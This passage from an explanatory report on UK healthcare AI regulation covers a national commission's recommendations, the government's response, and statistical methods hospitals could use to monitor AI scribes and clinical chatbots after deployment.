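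The commission also recommends continuous monitoring of AI-enabled medical devices throughout their working life. Manufacturers would have a process for reporting declining performance as well as incidents, and the public could search for safety information about a particular device. The MHRA would gain stronger enforcement powers, including the power to fine manufacturers that break the law. The commission also wants to improve the Yellow Card scheme.

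It raises concerns about Class I, the lowest risk class, because manufacturers have placed many AI products there by their own declaration and regulators know little about the products' risks or benefits. Some of these products may need outside scrutiny before use.

Other recommendations concern the organisations that use AI. Contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers should set out which risk controls each side will run, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". Health departments should develop a readiness toolkit that providers can use to judge whether they have the staff and procedures to use a product safely. Providers would share their methods in return for access to those of others. The NHS's *Shaping safer AI adoption* already describes a readiness framework and checklist, which a project team developed after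 workshops with the public and professionals and is now refining through a national survey and interviews.

### The evidence behind the recommendations

The commission's call for evidence ran from December 2025 to 2 February 2026 and drew 761 responses. HTN reports that 73% of respondents disagreed that the present framework is sufficient to ensure safety and performance. 61% thought its requirements for clinical evidence were insufficient, and 65% wanted more surveillance after products go on sale.

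These people and organisations chose to respond and could skip any question, so 73% is not an estimate of what British clinicians think. According to the MHRA's (2026) summary of responses, most healthcare professionals, providers and companies wanted significant reform but not a complete overhaul, while patients and the public split almost evenly between the two (34% and 35%). Respondents broadly agreed that responsibility should be shared, but disagreed on whether the clinician, the provider or the manufacturer should be liable for harm.

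The Health Foundation, a charity and the commission's research partner, also held workshops with 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. Their top priority was accuracy. The group was small, but its members had time to work through the subject, unlike most people who answer a consultation.

### Who the recommendations would reach

Most of the measures depend on a product being a medical device or on a hospital buying it.

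| Measure | Summarising scribe that a hospital buys | Chatbot on a doctor's personal account |
|---|---|---|
| Staged authorisation, continuous monitoring, fines | Only if the scribe counts as a device | Only if the chatbot counts as a device |
| Closer attention to Class I | Little effect, since these scribes no longer need Class I status | None |
| Risk controls in contracts | Could apply, because the hospital is a buyer | None, because the hospital has no contract |
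| Readiness toolkit | Could help the hospital prepare | Could prompt a staff policy, but no check on the chatbot |
| Better Yellow Card scheme | Depends on whether the MHRA extends it beyond devices | The same |
| Redress for poor care | Applies whatever tool contributed | Applies, though the patient may never learn that a chatbot was involved |

The MHRA's guidance put summarising scribes outside device law six weeks before the commission recommended closer monitoring of devices, so under that guidance the monitoring would not cover them. A consumer chatbot that makes no medical claims was probably outside it already. The commission's first recommendation, on how the MHRA decides what counts as a device and in which class, has the most potential to change this. A wider definition would bring more products under all the other device measures, and a narrower one would remove some.

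MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 6 October, accepts all 44 recommendations. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) lists the first steps: draft guidance on changes to AI devices by December 2026, a consultation on classification in 2027 and a full timetable by spring 2027. On staged authorisation, however, the government has promised only to explore new pathways. Robinson (2026), in *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*, also reports a commitment to improve patients' routes to redress.

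The MHRA has not decided how continuous monitoring should work. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) describes the third phase of the AI Airlock, the regulator's testing programme, in which developers and healthcare providers will try ways to monitor devices after deployment. Jennifer Dixon, the Health Foundation's chief executive, thinks the real test will be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to monitor them.

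### Comparing notes with recordings

The most direct way to monitor a scribe is to pick signed notes at random and compare each one with the recording. The reviewer can find fabrications, omissions and statements attributed to the wrong person. If the reviewer also compares the scribe's draft with the signed note, they can see which errors the clinician corrected. Reading the transcript is quicker than listening to the recording, but it hides transcription errors.

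The main burden of checking a scribe's notes is the skilled time it takes. If each check takes ten minutes, a hospital needs 50 hours to check a sample of 300 notes. Even if it finds no serious errors, it cannot conclude that the scribe is safe, because the sample cannot rule out a true rate of about 1% at the usual 95% confidence. If 1% of all notes contained a serious error, the chance of drawing 300 notes without one would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. In a clinic that writes 20,000 notes a year, a 1% rate would mean 200 notes with a serious error.

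Under the statistical rule of three, if n checks find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by n. Lowering that upper limit to 0.1% requires checking 3,000 notes without finding an error, which takes 500 hours at 10 minutes each.

Results from real deployments have similar margins of error. In the California pilot described earlier, physicians found an error posing a serious risk in 19 of 356 notes, or 5.3%. They did not choose those notes at random, but even if they had, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 3.4% to 8.2%. The Kenyan reviewers found harmful recommendations in 7.8% of 1,469 consultations, and their larger sample gives a narrower range, from about 6.6% to 9.3%. Both are single estimates, so neither shows whether the tool was getting better or worse.

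Detecting a change takes many more notes, because chance affects the samples from both periods. The table gives the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed.

| Rise in the share of notes with an error | Notes to check in each period | Reviewers' time for both periods |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 435 | 145 hours |
| 2% to 4% | 1,140 | 380 hours |
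| 2% to 3% | 3,830 | 1,280 hours |
| 0.5% to 1% | 4,670 | 1,560 hours |

If a model update doubled omissions from 2% to 4%, a hospital that checked 100 notes a month would need more than 11 months of notes written after the update to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. By then the supplier might well have updated the model again. Checking for changes more often makes false alarms more likely. Twelve independent comparisons in a year, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, have a 46% chance of producing at least one.

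These figures hold only if reviewers notice every error. In one of the studies that Fox and colleagues collected, clinicians with the source document found only about half of the omissions. At that detection rate, a rise in errors from 2% to 4% would look like a rise from 1% to 2%, and the hospital would need about 2,320 notes from each period instead of 1,140. Finding no errors in its 300 notes would be compatible with a true error rate of about 2%.

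A rise in omissions is even harder to detect in small groups of patients. If 5% of the clinic's patients need an interpreter, the clinic writes 1,000 notes a year for them. Checking every one would not be enough to detect a rise in the omission rate from 2% to 4% with the same confidence.

Pooling checks across hospitals greatly reduces the work for each one. Twenty hospitals with the same version of a scribe could reach 1,140 notes by checking 57 each, which is less than ten hours' work per hospital. The commission's plan has providers share their methods but not their results, though sharing results would be a natural extension.

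### Rerunning fixed test cases

A hospital can also keep a set of recorded consultations with agreed correct answers and run them through the scribe before and after every model update. Because both versions process the same recordings, differences between patients do not affect the comparison.

Suppose the set has 100 recordings in which the patient reports a drug allergy. The new version omits the allergy from eight notes where the old version included it, and corrects none of the old version's mistakes. If the versions were equally good, each change would be as likely to be an improvement as an error, and all eight would go the same way less than 1% of the time. With a hundred well-chosen recordings, the hospital can therefore detect a large deterioration that might take a year to find by random sampling. Since the same model can write different notes from the same recording, the hospital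 should run each recording several times.

Most of the work comes at the start, in making recordings and agreeing what each note must contain. Marking the notes is then quick, because the reviewer looks for a short list of facts.

The method finds only the failures that somebody thought to test for. A set recorded by actors in a quiet room will not show how the scribe handles a crying child. A supplier that obtains the recordings can also adjust its product to do well on them. To make this harder, the hospital can keep its cases private and replace some each year. It also needs notice of updates so that it can test each new version before clinicians use it with patients. Without notice, it could rerun the set every week, which might reveal unannounced changes.

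### Tracking clinicians' edits

Record systems can store both the scribe's draft and the signed note, so software can count clinicians' edits to every note using almost no staff time. A sudden jump in edits after an update is a useful warning, much like the shifts that the Wisconsin trial team watched for.

A fall in edits can mean better drafts or less careful reading, as the earlier example of 1,000 notes showed. The hospital's average also depends on who is working, because some physicians edit far more than others, so it could change during a week of holidays even if the scribe stays the same. Comparing each clinician with their own past edits removes that problem. Counting changes to drugs, doses and allergies separately keeps a few important corrections from being overlooked among stylistic changes.

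To tell whether drafts have improved or clinicians are reading them less carefully, the hospital has to measure attention separately. It could give clinicians practice notes containing known errors, as Biro and colleagues did in their experiment with patient messages, and count how many they catch. Clinicians would probably catch more errors in this test than in a busy clinic.

Better design is part of the remedy. HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) welcomes a recommendation that the MHRA advise manufacturers on human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. Requiring clinicians to confirm each allergy on screen may prevent more errors than reminding them to read carefully.

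### Checking with a second model

A second language model can compare every note with its transcript and flag possible errors. This is cheap to run, but someone has to review what it flags.

The more sensitive checker that Fox, Markham and colleagues tested flagged 36.9% of incomplete notes and 6.2% of complete ones. If it did as well on the clinic's 20,000 notes, of which 400 (2%) omit something important, it would flag 148 of those and about 1,215 complete notes. Roughly one flag in nine would be right. Checking all 1,363 flagged notes would take 227 hours. In the same time, a reviewer checking randomly chosen notes would find only about 27 omissions, so using the checker would help reviewers find more than five times as many. It would still miss 252 of the 400.

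The checker is much worse at detecting change. If the scribe's omissions doubled from 2% to 4%, the share of notes flagged would rise only from 6.8% to 7.4%, because most flags are false alarms either way. Relying on that share alone, the hospital would need about 27,500 notes in each period to have the same 80% chance of detecting the change. Although the checker reads every note, the hospital produces fewer than that in a year.

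An automated checker can also miss errors. One that reads only the transcript cannot detect that the speech software misheard a drug's name, and one built on the same model as the scribe may share its mistakes. Fox and colleagues found that the same checking model confirms far more errors under lenient instructions than under strict ones. If the supplier updated the checker without notice, the scribe might appear to have improved or deteriorated overnight.

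For most hospitals, the sensible combination is probably to test the tool on a fixed set of cases before each update, use a checker to select notes for review, and review a modest random sample to estimate how many errors the checker misses. Some hospitals will buy monitoring instead. Haris Shuaib, chief executive of Newton's Tree, which monitors AI in NHS deployments, told the MHRA that performance can change once systems are in routine use. His company sells monitoring and he gave no figures, but the claim fits what researchers have found when they changed a model's instructions.

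### Outputs and versions that the hospital cannot see

All four methods need the tool's output, and comparing periods also requires knowing which version produced it. When a doctor asks a personal chatbot about kidney tablets, the hospital has neither, and it cannot randomly sample questions it does not know about. It could buy its own account and run test cases through the same chatbot, which is worth doing for popular products. However, the doctor's account might have a different model, different settings or earlier conversations that affect the answer.

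The signed discharge letter is still in the patient's record, so reviewers could compare letters with blood results and find dangerous advice whatever its source. That would protect patients, and hospitals already do similar audits. But the review would not identify the chatbot behind a pattern of errors, so nobody could alert its maker.

### Duties on companies that market to clinicians

A government could put duties on any company that markets an AI model to clinicians or checks their licences at sign-up, whether or not the product is a medical device. The company might have to identify each version, announce changes, test every version on independent cases and publish the results. One academic researcher who answered the commission's call for evidence wanted regulations to require more transparency from vendors, because risks and benefits cannot be properly assessed without it.

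These companies are in the best position to monitor. At the average rate in the Harvard study, OpenEvidence received 1,140 questions in less than six minutes. A hospital would need months to collect as many. Specialists would still have to judge the answers. The company usually cannot see what happened to the patient, so it would also need a way to receive reports from hospitals.

The objection to these duties is their cost, particularly for a small company. Regulators could scale them to the number of clinicians who use the product, so that a start-up with 200 users would only have to identify its versions and accept complaints. It would be harder to stop a company from avoiding the duties by no longer mentioning doctors in its advertising while keeping the same doctors as users. Makers of general chatbots would have no duties to begin with. In Britain, the MHRA has no power over products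 outside device law, so imposing new duties on them would also require new legislation or a different regulator.

### Logged access through the hospital

A hospital can set up a gateway without waiting for legislation. The gateway is a page inside the hospital's own systems where staff can use one or more general models under a contract. It records each question, answer and model version. Reviewers can then sample answers as they would sample clinical notes, rerun real questions after a model update and search for similar cases when something goes wrong.

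Staff may reasonably see a log of their questions as surveillance. A doctor's questions reveal what the doctor does not know, and a manager could use them in a dispute or a lawyer could ask for them after a patient's death. The hospital can reduce the risk by giving the log to a small safety team, removing names before review, deleting entries after a fixed period and agreeing with staff representatives that managers will not use it for routine performance checks. It cannot promise complete secrecy, because a court might order disclosure of the log, as it might of a personal chat history.

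These protections also matter for data quality. If doctors type routine questions into the gateway and take embarrassing ones to their phones, the sample will come from the safer part of what they ask. An anonymous survey could estimate how much use remains outside the gateway, but not how good the answers are there.

A gateway costs money, and reviewing chatbot answers is slower than reviewing notes because a specialist has to work out the right advice. Doctors will avoid the gateway if it takes longer to open than an app. Putting a button in the patient record and not requiring approval for each question would remove most of the delay. The hospital still has to define the uses it allows and write a safety case for them.

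### Rules based on actual use

The law could also regulate a product by how clinicians use it instead of by what its maker intends. ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from the University of Cambridge, argues that besides asking whether a model is safe, healthcare institutions have to ask, "Is this system being used safely, here, by these people ..." The call for evidence also included a question about how anyone monitors whether products are used for their intended purpose.

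Such a rule might apply once a regulator had evidence that, say, 10,000 clinicians in the country regularly used a general chatbot for decisions about patients. It would close the gap left by modest product descriptions. It would not apply to word processors if it covered only software that generates the advice.

Clinicians' use of general chatbots is difficult to measure. The Harvard researchers could classify OpenEvidence's queries because nearly everyone there was a clinician. A general chatbot's maker would have to work out which users are doctors and which questions concern real patients, which would mean examining many private conversations. National surveys would be less intrusive but also less precise.

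The strongest objection is that access would slow. A company facing full device regulation might block clinical questions, and patients would lose some good advice along with the bad. GPT-5.4 improved doctors' management plans in the randomised study described earlier, so a block could itself cause harm. Regulators could answer this objection by attaching lighter duties to actual use. A company past the threshold could keep its chatbot available while it labelled versions, allowed independent testing on common clinical tasks and passed on reports of serious harm.

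The government's first steps don't commit it to such a rule, but the 2027 consultation on classification is an obvious place to raise it. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that American and British officials discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI at a conference in Boston. A company that sells the same chatbot in both countries would spend much less on producing version labels and test results if the two regulators asked for them in the same form.
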